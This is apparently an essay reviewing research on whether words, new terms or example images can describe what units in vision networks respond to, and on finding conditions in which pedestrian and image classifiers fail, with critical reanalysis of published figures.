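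The twin ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs for each neuron. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, read detailed captions of the 15 that excited the neuron most and wrote a description. For neurons with enough background activity to be suppressed, it also described the 15 photographs with the weakest responses. An image generator drew new pictures from each description, and the researchers adjusted the pictures' position, size and angle before measuring the twin's response. As a control, they made the same adjustments to random photographs.

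| Area and type of description | Threshold | Neurons whose best generated picture passed | Random photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, exciting | Above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V1, exciting | Above 95% of photographs | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V4, suppressing | Below 95% of photographs | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, suppressing | Below 95% of photographs | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The descriptions of V1 neurons mentioned edges, their orientation and the fineness of patterns, the same features that decades of experiments had already found. This match is good evidence that the method can recover a real preference. But about 43 per cent of the V1 neurons tested for suppression had no effective description of what suppresses them. Lad and colleagues suggest this is because one description can't cover the many ways an image can fail to excite a neuron, or because current models are bad at describing and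 drawing precise angles and spacings.

The 96 per cent comes from a test of whether a description can produce at least one picture in the top 5 per cent, a range that includes 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs. The invented dog unit would pass easily. Lad and colleagues did not measure how much of a neuron's response words predict. Their nearest measure of overall fit was whether neurons that respond similarly also have similar descriptions. The correlation was 0.36 in V4 and 0.23 in V1. When an image network's summary of each neuron's top images replaced the words, the correlation rose to 0.52 in V4 and 0.62 in V1, so the words lost information that the pictures contained.

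The results also depend on the twin. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons whose responses the twin predicted reasonably well, which excluded 48 per cent of the recorded V4 neurons. The V4 twin's predictions are based on a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, so if any V4 neurons responded to faint patterns, the twin would be unlikely to show it. These neurons may therefore look easier to describe than the units of a standard vision network partly because of how they were selected and tested.

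### Distinctions the describer cannot make

A method that relies on an image-text model can only describe differences between images that the model encodes. If CLIP's image encoder gives two images the same list of numbers, every phrase gets the same score on both. If their lists, scaled to length 1, are 0.01 apart, no phrase's score can differ between them by more than 0.01. A unit might respond strongly to one of these images and not at all to the other, but CLIP-Dissect would have almost no information for describing that difference, however many words it had to choose from.

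LINE avoids part of this problem because it scores descriptions by the unit's own activity. But a language model still has to propose the description, and an image generator has to depict it. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that the generator could fail on abstract phrases such as "weighted axis", and they expect trouble with medical and satellite images. Ji and colleagues tested their method on satellite images, and its activation rate fell to 75 per cent, from 84 on ordinary scenes, while CLIP-Dissect's fell from 57 to 43. Lad and colleagues warn that their captioner, image generator and digital twin were all trained on similar photographs, so the outputs of the three may agree on features common in such photographs without revealing much about the neuron.

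Suppose we used these methods on the unit that tracks the fine texture in the toy pedestrian detector. No caption mentions the texture, so the image generator has never learned to add it on request, and the image-text model may not detect it. The best available description would be "pedestrian", because pedestrians usually have the texture. The mannequins that activate the unit and the pedestrians that don't would lower the correlation. An engineer could infer from this that the description was incomplete, but couldn't identify the texture as the missing part.

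## Can new words or example images convey what existing words miss?

An engineer who couldn't describe the fine texture might still be able to show it with example patches. Hewitt and colleagues would also give the texture a name, so that people could refer to it in sentences, including written operating conditions. The name would help only if people could learn from the patches to recognise the texture elsewhere.

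### The case for new words

Hewitt and colleagues assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, so some concepts belong to both, some only to people and some only to a machine. They suggest that a machine-only concept may lie behind move 37, which AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players and AlphaGo won the game, but nobody has yet identified the general pattern behind the move. On this view, understanding a machine is a communication problem, and people usually coin a word when they need to communicate about something new.

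A new word has to be simple enough to understand but detailed enough to help predict what a network will do. A complete record of a network's calculations is already available, but it is too detailed for a reader to understand. "AlphaZero doesn't mind giving up material for a positional advantage" is easy to understand, but it is too vague to help much in predicting what the chess program AlphaZero will do next.

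Hewitt and colleagues grant that long descriptions could replace new words, but consider them too cumbersome. They also reject the hope of mapping every feature inside a network and what it does. They doubt that such a map could keep up as networks grow, and add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, but still don't understand how the worm works. The comparison is a little unfair, because the worm's wiring diagram doesn't show what each cell does, whereas the proposed map would. But that map would need a description of each feature, and the best short descriptions of single units explain only a few per cent of their activity.

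### How a language model learns a new word

A language model represents each word in its vocabulary by a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new word w with its own embedding, E_w, and leave the rest of the model fixed. They then collect prompts that contain w, such as "Give me a w answer", and pair each prompt x with a response y_c that shows the concept and a response y_r that doesn't. Training looks for

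min over E_w of E[ L(x, y_c, y_r) ],

where the loss L is small when the model favours y_c over y_r, and E is the average over the examples. Since only the new embedding changes, the model behaves exactly as before whenever a prompt doesn't contain w.

In one demonstration, a Gemma model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses included the right number only about 20 per cent of the time. Ten random guesses would include it 69 per cent of the time. Adding a new word trained to mean "diverse" made the model's guesses much more varied. Another new word made Gemma meet requested response lengths that it never met without the word.

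Both of these words convey a human concept to a machine. To convey a machine's concept to humans, Hewitt and colleagues trained a word on responses that Gemma had rated highly. When they asked for extremely "good" answers in this new sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. They still used an existing word to explain the new one, describing one of the "good" answers as effusive.

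In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, including flattery and wrong answers. On average, a new word moved Gemma's behaviour 92 per cent of the way from its default to the training examples. The researchers then asked Gemma what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with Gemma's explanation. These explanations, in ordinary English, moved the behaviour 83 per cent of the way. For a word that made Gemma say "like" more often, the explanation moved it only 32 per cent of the way, compared with 103 per cent for the word itself.

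For most of these concepts, existing words worked nearly as well as the new one. This is hardly surprising, because the researchers produced the training examples by asking another model for those concepts in English. A fair test of whether new words are needed would have to start from a concept that nobody could request by name.

Gemma also gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" shortened Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it worked on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. An English description can therefore control a model reliably and still mislead a human reader.

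All of this work concerns language models, as does a later study, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025). Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test with images in *Would you still call this Dax?*. They showed five vision-language models an object with an invented name, then a changed version of the object, and asked how far the models agreed that the name fitted both. Thirty people answered the same question for 800 pairs of images.

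Given one named example, both people and models treated a change of shape as more important than a change of texture, but the models applied the name to many changed objects that people rejected. The models were small or are now dated, so newer ones may do better. The objects were also plainly visible and designed by people. Nobody seems to have trained a new word for a pattern inside a vision network and then checked whether people could learn it.

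### Teaching grandmasters by example

The best-known attempt to teach people a machine's concepts used chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without using human games, and plays better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for directions in its internal activity that corresponded to plans, preferring directions that used few of the numbers making up that activity. They kept a direction only if it contained information missing from the activity produced by human games, and if another AI system could learn the concept from examples.

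For each remaining concept, they chose chess positions in which it mattered. Four grandmasters, all among the world's best players, went through three phases:

1. They chose moves in four positions for each of three or four concepts.
2. They studied the same positions with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the continuations it had calculated.
3. They chose moves in new positions for the same concepts.

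An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The published percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together the players went from 13 to 24 correct answers out of 52. One concept combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's, and the player who studied it went from zero to two correct answers out of four. Another concept involved valuing space over material. A player found AlphaZero's move before being taught this concept but missed the AlphaZero move in a later position.

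All the players improved, but the study had no control group, and it tested them on different positions before and after teaching. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that these positions may have varied in difficulty. The players may also have learned to expect unusual moves from AlphaZero in general, without learning any particular concept. Testing them on concepts they hadn't studied would have helped separate these explanations.

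Hewitt and colleagues cite the study as evidence that a machine's concepts can be alien to people but still learnable. The study gives some support to that claim, at least for concepts selected because they were easy to teach. It gives less support to the claim that people need new words, because the grandmasters learned from examples alone. Schut and colleagues deliberately relied on the players' ability to generalise from positions so that they wouldn't need new language.

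### A new name for a pattern in tumour images

In medicine, researchers have coined a term for something a vision network helped them find. Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, trained a network to predict survival from microscope slides of tumours. Facts that doctors already record, such as the tumour's stage and the patient's age, explained only 18 per cent of the variation in the network's scores.

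Wulczyn and colleagues used another network to sort small patches of the slides into 200 groups by visual similarity. The amount of each group in a patient's slides explained 73 to 80 per cent of the variation, and ten of the groups explained about 60 per cent. The group most strongly linked to high risk, which they called the "tumor-adipose feature", showed small clusters of abnormal tumour cells next to fat.

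Five people then judged whether the feature was present in 200 patches. The three who weren't pathologists were right 90.0, 93.0 and 95.5 per cent of the time, and the two pathologists were right 87.0 and 90.5 per cent of the time. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning-Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) found that pathologists could also score the feature consistently in an independent set of cases, and that their scores helped separate patients by risk.

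This is the clearest success for a new term in vision, because people learned it and applied it correctly to new images. But the existing words "tumour cells next to fat" also describe the pattern fairly well. Pathologists independently reported a similar pattern, direct contact between tumour and fat cells, in the same year and named it SARIFA, according to *The SARIFA biomarker in the context of basic research of lipid-driven cancers*. The new term seems to have been useful mainly because it was short and drew attention to something worth checking, much as Hewitt and colleagues argue for "house".

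The method also favoured patterns that people can see, because it grouped patches by how similar they looked. The source of the remaining 20 to 27 per cent of the variation may be harder to name. The match with the network's scores does not prove that the network uses the feature, because a separate network produced the groups.

Photographs of the retina may be a harder case. Networks can predict a person's sex from them, which ophthalmologists can't do above chance, according to *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*. Someone could invent a name for the difference, but even specialists couldn't apply the name without further training.

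Practice with feedback can teach people a pattern that nobody has explained to them. Hegdé (2020), in *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, showed untrained people mammograms and told them after each answer whether they were right. They learned to detect certain signs of cancer better than chance, and their eye movements over the images also changed.

### Predicting a unit's response from example images

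If examples can stand in for words, people who see what activates a unit should be able to predict its response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on GoogLeNet, an early image classifier. Participants saw up to nine images that strongly activated part of the network, usually alongside images that activated it least, and then predicted which of two new photographs would activate it more.

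With ordinary photographs as examples, people were right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They were right 82 per cent of the time with synthetic images, which an algorithm had adjusted to activate the same part of the network as strongly as possible. With only one example, accuracy fell to 73 per cent for photographs and 65 per cent for synthetic images. People who worked with such networks did no better than people who didn't, so the skill doesn't seem to depend on technical vocabulary.

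The two new photographs in each trial came from opposite ends of the unit's range of activity, which made the task as easy as possible. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the test on 767 units from nine networks, with more than 1,900 people. Accuracy with natural examples was around 80 per cent for every network. When they used less extreme test photographs for two of the networks, at the 99th percentile of a unit's activity instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance.

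A photograph at the 99th percentile still activates the unit more than 99 in 100 others do. If people can't recognise such a photograph, they have learned what the images that activate the unit most look like, but not what it generally responds to. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that the harder task was fair because the units' activity tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster of extreme responses. But a unit whose activity tapers off smoothly can still respond to different things at different strengths, like the invented unit that responds strongly to some dogs and weakly to hay.

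Even the original scores were too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) reran the test after replacing the most activating examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should have had to guess, but they still got 60.0 per cent right for a ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer. They could sometimes find the answer by ruling out the photograph that resembled the least activating examples.

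Colin and colleagues therefore designed tasks without a wrong answer to eliminate. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in six vision transformers, and showed people nine photographs that activated a feature, maps of where it was active and one synthetic image. Some people clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A score of 50 is chance on this task. Others described the feature in their own words, and the researchers used a language model to measure how similar different people's descriptions were. The table leaves out the smaller of two networks trained on labelled images:

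| Network | Locating the feature | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's features, although they located them least accurately and agreed least about what those features were. People's confidence that they understand a set of examples is therefore poor evidence that they do. The high scores for locating features show that examples convey something. But people only had to say where a feature was, and to use a new word for it they would also need to tell whether it was present at all.

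### Do better models come to share human concepts?

New words might be unnecessary if machines' concepts will eventually match ours. Some people expect this because larger models keep getting better at human tasks. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will not close, because adversarial examples will probably continue to exist and people will not be able to reason about them. They also expect superhuman machines to widen the gap.

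Adversarial examples are an awkward choice for this argument. Hewitt and colleagues want new words to refer to things just beyond what people already understand, so that people can learn them. If people can't reason about adversarial patterns at all, naming the patterns won't help. The claim about superhuman machines isn't conclusive either, because Schut and colleagues note that a machine can outperform people through sheer computing power. Such a machine might have no concepts that people lack.

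Evidence is mixed on whether models approach a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) traces the idea to a 2024 proposal by Huh and colleagues. In vision, *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) reports that the representations of better-performing networks are more similar to one another and to activity in the human visual cortex.

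Some of this similarity may come from the way researchers measure it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks get higher similarity scores partly because of their size. The researchers corrected for this by comparing each score with the scores the same networks get when the matching between their inputs is scrambled. Most of the convergence in overall structure then disappeared, but the networks still tended to have the same inputs as close neighbours. For example, two networks might both place a photograph of a fox nearest to those of a wolf and a dog, but differ in how far apart they place the three.

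Shi, Han and colleagues (*From Plato to Aristotle*, 2026) replied in October that the correction itself can remove the trend when researchers compare many pairs of layers and correct only the highest score. They consider it an open question whether overall structure converges.

Neither result shows that people would find a larger network's features easier to name. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this directly and found no improvement with larger networks or more training images. In Colin and colleagues' study, the four networks with broader training classified ImageNet photographs better than the ViT-B, but people found their features harder to locate and describe. Six networks are too few to rule out a weak relationship between ability and interpretability, but the results do count against the idea that abler networks are automatically easier to interpret.

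Training may matter more than size. Features were easier to understand in networks whose broad judgements of similarity matched people's, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), further training based on human similarity judgements raised the accuracy with which nine networks predicted people's choices among three objects from 48.0 to 57.9 per cent. The networks still often disagreed with people. These judgements also concern whole objects, so a network could match them while still relying on a faint texture that people cannot see.

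### What people must be able to do with a new word

A new word describes a pattern only if people who have learned it can apply it correctly to images they haven't seen. The test images should include weak examples of the pattern, and similar-looking images that lack it. Otherwise people might pass the test by recognising only the extreme cases, as they did with the units. The test should also include one comparison group that sees the same examples without the word, and another that reads a careful description in ordinary words. These groups would help show whether the examples alone explain a success, and whether the new word conveys anything a longer phrase doesn't.

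The rarer a pattern is, the more accurate people need to be at spotting it, as with the raters of unit descriptions. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* tested the tumor-adipose feature on equal numbers of patches with and without it. If one pedestrian in 100 had a pattern, and people were right 90 per cent of the time whether or not it was present, only about one in twelve of the pedestrians they picked out would have it.

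A word for the fine texture in the toy detector would probably fail this test. Engineers could measure the texture with a program and use the word among themselves. But a regulator couldn't tell by looking at a street whether the texture was present, so they would need the program to check any operating condition that used the word.

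## Can conditions stated in words locate a network's failures?

A regulator who can't recognise the fine texture might still be able to use a word for something that tends to go with it, such as long dark coats. In the toy detector's test set of 100 patches, 12 show these coats, and the detector gets 10 of those wrong. An engineer would want to know this error rate and also the condition's share of all errors, because ruling out the condition would leave the other errors. The toy detector makes 20 errors in total, so half of them occur on patches with dark coats.

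The two figures are related:

share of errors = share of images × (error rate in the slice ÷ overall error rate).

For the coats, this share is 12% × (83% ÷ 20%) = 50%. A rare condition can therefore have a high error rate and still account for very few errors. Studies tend to report error rates, but some publish enough figures to calculate the share as well.

Researchers call the search for such conditions slice discovery. They either group a network's errors and then try to name the groups, or choose a list of attributes and search it for combinations with high error rates.

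### Grouping the errors before naming them

Images that a network treats as similar tend to lie close together in its last layer before the output. In *The Spotlight*, d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) looked for regions of that layer where the loss is high. They give an image with activity x the weight

k = max(1 − τ‖x − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre μ and falls to 0 further away, more quickly if τ is larger. A program adjusts μ and τ to make the weighted average loss as high as possible, while keeping the total weight above a minimum, about 2 per cent of the images for vision networks. Without the minimum, the region could shrink around the single worst image.

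On a network that guessed people's gender from photographs, Spotlight found separate regions for faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. On ImageNet the regions were vaguer, such as people at work, or green plants that often had an animal hiding in them. Spotlight doesn't name the regions, so a person has to work out what the images in each one share.

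*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) names groups of images automatically. It represents each image with CLIP's list of numbers instead of the network's own activity, then groups images that have similar lists, the same correct label and the same prediction. To name a group, it averages the group's lists, subtracts the average for the group's most common class and picks the phrase that best matches the result. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of missed pedestrians would be "pedestrian".

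Eyuboglu and colleagues tested this on 1,235 cases with a known weak slice, created, for example, by making one kind of image rare in training. The cases included photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino found the weak slice in 36 per cent of them. For photographs, it ranked the correct name or a synonym first in 35 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on what had caused the weakness. The researchers had built all of these slices from existing labels, so a correct name always existed. They warn that such a tool could give engineers a false sense of security about failures it doesn't catch.

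Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, also use CLIP's lists. For each class they fit a linear rule that separates the images the network got right from those it got wrong, then look for the caption that points furthest towards the errors. In one test, a network learned to judge age from photographs in which most of the old people were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up a third of the test images but 89 per cent of those the rule flagged as likely errors. In another test, they made one of the five kinds of image in each of 20 classes rare, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The method ranked the caption for the rare kind first in 80 per cent of the classes, but it had only five captions to choose from.

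The rule's accuracy on held-out images also shows whether the errors follow any simple pattern in CLIP's lists. If the rule is barely more accurate than guessing, there is little reason to trust the caption.

Spotlight can find failures that depend on something CLIP doesn't encode, because it searches the network's own activity. If we ran it on the pedestrians in the toy test set, it could find the ten without the texture, all of which the network missed. But a person looking at those ten would see that they all wear long dark coats, and would name the region after the coats.

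### Do people name the groups correctly?

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether the names people give to such groups accurately describe the network. They used a network that detects objects in everyday photographs and chose five kinds of object, including trains, giraffes and broccoli. Fifteen computer science students looked at groups of 20 photographs and described where they thought the network did badly. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the network's errors.

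The researchers then looked for more photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the network's accuracy on those photographs was at least 20 percentage points lower than for that kind of object in general. They found enough photographs to check 136 of the 180 descriptions. The descriptions were correct 73 per cent of the time for Domino, 49 per cent for PlaneSpot and 35 per cent for the random errors. Only Domino's lead over the random errors was statistically significant.

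Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between how many images in a group a description fits and whether the description is correct. Descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs were correct only 60 per cent of the time. Earlier work had often assumed that a description must be right if it fits most of the images.

The likely reason is that these methods deliberately pick out errors. Suppose a network misses 100 of 1,000 trains photographed at dusk, which is no worse than its error rate on trains in general. The method might show people 20 of those 100, and they would accurately describe them as trains at dusk. But they would never see the 900 that the network recognized.

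People also disagreed about how to describe the groups. Three students saw each group, and all three gave equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. One description they agreed on was "broccoli on pizza". For 30 per cent of the groups, all three descriptions were different.

### Choosing the attributes first

If engineers choose the attributes in advance, nobody has to guess what a group means. Gannamaneni and colleagues, most of them at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, start from attributes of the kind that safety experts might put in an operational design domain. CLIP labels every image with these attributes. A search program called SliceLine then tries each attribute, and each pair of attributes, and ranks the resulting slices by

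score = 0.95 × (e_S − e)/e − 0.05 × (N − n)/n,

where e_S is the error rate in the slice, e is the overall error rate, and the slice contains n of the N images. The second term penalises small slices. A slice with a tenth of the images and twice the average error rate scores 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5. A slice with a hundredth of the images needs more than six times the average error rate just to reach zero, and the program ignores anything smaller. The search therefore favours common weaknesses, and could easily pass over a detector that missed most wheelchair users.

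CLIP's labels are often wrong, which usually makes a weak slice look better than it is. If some of the people labelled "wearing a hat" have no hat, their lower error rate brings down the average for the group. Gannamaneni and colleagues correct for this. Let C mean that the label is present and S that the attribute really is. Let p be the share of images with the label that have the attribute, and q the share of images without the label that don't have it. Then

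observed error with the label = p × (true error with the attribute) + (1 − p) × (true error without it),

and there is a matching equation for images without the label. Solving the pair gives

error(S) = [ q × error(C) − (1 − p) × error(not C) ] / (p + q − 1).

Suppose the network gets 30 per cent of the images with the label wrong and 5 per cent of those without it, and that p is 0.6 and q is 0.98. The true error rate is then

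(0.98 × 0.30 − 0.4 × 0.05) / 0.58 = 0.274 / 0.58 ≈ 47 per cent.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to the network's. Suppose CLIP tends to mislabel dim photographs as showing hats, and the network fails on 30 per cent of the photographs with that label, whether or not they really show a hat, and on 5 per cent of the rest. The true error rate for hats can't be above 30 per cent, but the formula gives 47 per cent. The complete version has extra terms for this dependence, but Gannamaneni and colleagues leave them out of the search because estimating them would take a great deal of human labelling.

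In simulations with known weak slices and poor labels, a search on the uncorrected error rates found only a few of the slices. Combined with a search on the corrected rates, it found most of them but also produced more false alarms, which the researchers consider acceptable for the sake of safety.

### People in hats

Their first real test ran a general-purpose image classifier on CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits. Every portrait shows a person, so any other answer counted as an error. The classifier was wrong 5.6 per cent of the time, and one of its most common wrong answers was "artifact". CelebA includes human labels for attributes such as hats, beards and glasses, so the researchers could check their estimates against these labels.

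All seven of the method's top slices combined hats with another attribute, such as having no beard. For women in hats, the estimated error rate was 38 per cent using CLIP's labels and 61 per cent after correction, while the true rate was 69 per cent. The correction brought the estimate closer to the true rate in five of the seven slices, left it equally far off in one, and moved it further away in the other. On average, the corrected rates were off by about 10 percentage points and the uncorrected ones by 16.

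Gannamaneni and colleagues compared the best slices defined by the human labels with the top slice from each of the grouping methods. The table adds the largest of the hat slices:

| Slice | Share of images | Error rate | Share of all errors | Description supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing a hat and not bald | 4.8% | 44% | 38% | The attributes themselves |
| Domino | 5.8% | 62% | 64% | "a band photo of a person" and similar |
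| Spotlight | 2.0% | 92% | 33% | None |
| Failure direction | about 2.5% | 43% | 24% | "a photo of a person wearing a hat" |

The presence of a hat is easy to see, and it successfully locates many of the classifier's errors. Fewer than one portrait in 20 has a hat, but these portraits account for more than a third of the errors. The other 62 per cent of the errors are in portraits without hats, where the classifier is still wrong 3.6 per cent of the time.

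The groups overlapped little with the five best attribute slices. The overlap, measured as the number of images in both divided by the number in either, was 0.13 to 0.24 for Domino, 0.31 to 0.32 for Spotlight and 0.11 to 0.16 for the failure direction. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that a slice with 64 per cent of the errors is probably too general to act on, since no single concept is likely to explain so many. That is a fair criticism of Domino's description, because an engineer who read "a band photo of a person" would not know which photographs to collect.

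Domino's group was better than hats for locating errors, though, and it probably includes many failures that the chosen attributes don't describe. The group with the most errors was also one that nobody could describe well. Some of Domino's advantage is built in, because Domino and Spotlight use the network's errors to form their groups, while anyone can check for a hat without knowing how the network did.

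### Pedestrians on driving data

The same team then tested three networks on images from cars and trains. The attributes were age, gender, skin colour, clothing colour, blur and size, with occlusion or being a construction worker added where relevant. They left out the smallest figures, partly because neither CLIP nor people could label them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the search. To estimate how reliable the labels were, people checked 60 examples of each attribute. The worst slices were:

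| Images | Overall miss rate | Worst slice | Corrected miss rate | How often the labels were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDD100k (street scenes) | 5.7% | Occluded, not blurry | 22% | "Not blurry": 48% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 10% | "Adult": 99%; "dark skin": 55% |
| RailSem19 (railway scenes) | 64% | Young, dark skin | 100% | "Young": 42%; "dark skin": 56% |

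The labels for occlusion came with the BDD100k images, so they didn't depend on CLIP.

These figures are less certain than they look. All five top slices on BDD100k include "not blurry", which would mean that the detector does worse on clear images, but this could be chance. The two reliabilities for blur, 0.48 and 0.71, add up to only 1.19, so the formula divides by 0.19 and makes the gap between the groups about five times as large. Undoing this correction gives miss rates of about 7 per cent for people labelled "not blurry" and 5 per cent for the rest. With around 2,200 pedestrians in the test, that is a difference of roughly 15 missed people.

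The 100 per cent figure for the railway images has a similar problem. The published gap between this slice and the average implies that the formula gave about 110 per cent, which is impossible, and that the researchers capped it at 100.

On Cityscapes, all five top slices involved dark skin. If the estimates are right, dark-skinned people were about 13 per cent of the pedestrians and about half of the misses, so skin colour would leave the other half unexplained. But the published figures imply about 59 misses among all dark-skinned people and 72 among dark-skinned adults alone, which can't both be right. Missing some pedestrians more often because of their skin colour would be a serious enough weakness to justify checking the result with human labels for every pedestrian.

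Gannamaneni and colleagues state that their method can find weaknesses only along the dimensions they supply. They add that an ODD may leave out relevant concepts, and that the test images may not cover everything the system will encounter. In the toy detector, a list that included "long dark coat" would lead the search to the missed pedestrians. Without that entry, the search would return whichever combination of the listed terms came closest to describing them.

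### Occlusion and posture

The evidence is firmer where people have labelled the attribute. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) reports that a detector missed 27 per cent of largely occluded pedestrians and 3 per cent of fully visible ones on KITTI, a well-known set of driving images. It also reports that the detector matched 269 sightings of largely occluded pedestrians and 1,237 of fully visible ones. Together, these figures imply about 99 and 38 misses. Excluding partly occluded pedestrians, largely occluded ones account for about 72 per cent of the misses and 22 per cent of all sightings.

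Few attributes in this literature do better than that. But the detector found nearly three-quarters of the heavily occluded people, and more than a quarter of the people it missed were in full view, like the adult on the approved street.

"Occluded" may also be too broad. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) counts errors separately for people hidden by objects, by other pedestrians and by both. An engineer might address errors involving parked vans differently from errors involving crowds.

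Less obvious attributes matter too. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) found that several pedestrian detectors missed people more often when their legs were together than when they were apart, and more often from the side than from the front or back. People with their legs together are often standing still, for example at a crossing. "Standing still, seen from the side" is easy to understand, and engineers can use it to decide which training images to collect. It would make a poor operating condition, however, because a car can avoid driving in fog or at night but can't avoid encountering people who are standing still.

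A car would also have to recognise the condition before it could respond. *Occlusion for Free* proposes an occlusion score based on how much two estimates of a pedestrian's distance disagree. Among people the detector had found, the score was higher for a heavily occluded person than for a fully visible one 91 per cent of the time. In use, however, the score can be computed only for people the detector finds, so it can't be used to identify those it misses.

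### How many ImageNet errors do named factors cover?

For *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) had people annotate all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the factors that might make them difficult. An annotator compared each image with three typical examples of its class and ticked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, lighting, texture and occlusion. The annotator also described the differences in words, and the researchers used this description to choose one main factor for most images.

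They then calculated an error ratio for each factor, which is the error rate on images with that factor divided by the overall error rate. A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84 per cent accuracy, the highest ratios, between 2.02 and 2.11, were for unusual texture, occlusion by another object, and subcategory (an unusual type within a class, such as a minivan among cars).

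In the published counts, these three factors were the main factor in 283, 80 and 586 images, about 2 per cent of the total. Their error rates were roughly double the average, so they account for only about 4 per cent of the transformer's errors. Even on these images, the transformer was right about two-thirds of the time. Pose or background was the main factor in nearly 30,000 images, so those images probably include most of the errors, but they also include most of the correct answers.

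The weak factors were much the same across more than 2,200 networks with different designs and training methods. Named conditions therefore seem to carry over between networks better than the invisible patterns do, at least for networks tested on the same images. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also found that ImageNet's labels were less accurate for the same factors, so some of the apparent weaknesses may be due to wrong labels.

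The other 96 per cent of errors may still follow patterns that people could name, because a list of 16 broad factors leaves out most of what people could say about a photograph. Some errors may also be borderline cases that no description could capture, like those that come and go when someone crops 2 per cent from the edges of the image.

### Asking a model to propose the conditions

Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used language models that can process images to write the list of attributes. These models can easily produce thousands of candidates, but the results can be too general to be useful. *VISLIX* (2025) groups a detector's errors and uses a language model to summarise them. Its summaries of missed people mention occlusion, dim light and partial visibility. In one case, its main explanation both for missing people and for reporting people who weren't there was limited visibility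 of the body.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes conditions in phrases such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model proposes some conditions from general knowledge and others from captions of the test images. A second model scores how well each condition fits each object, and the researchers keep a condition only if errors become more common as the score rises. They kept "dumpsters that look like trucks" but rejected "very distant cars" because errors showed no consistent trend as the score rose.

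They compared this with HiBug2, which searches combinations of short tags. To build the test, three experts studied the errors of several object detectors and defined 21 weak slices:

| Method | Conditions produced | Related to one of the experts' slices | Experts' slices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiBug2 (tags) | 3,666 | 36% | 71% |
| GH-ESD (sentences) | 102 | 74% | 90% |

The sentences did better partly because they can express relations, such as what is hiding the bicycle. A short list also produces fewer false alarms. If each of 3,666 slices had 50 images and a true error rate of 10 per cent, about 90 of them would show an error rate of at least 20 per cent by chance. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the language model that proposed GH-ESD's conditions, also judged whether they matched the experts' slices, so the comparison may be biased towards its own wording.

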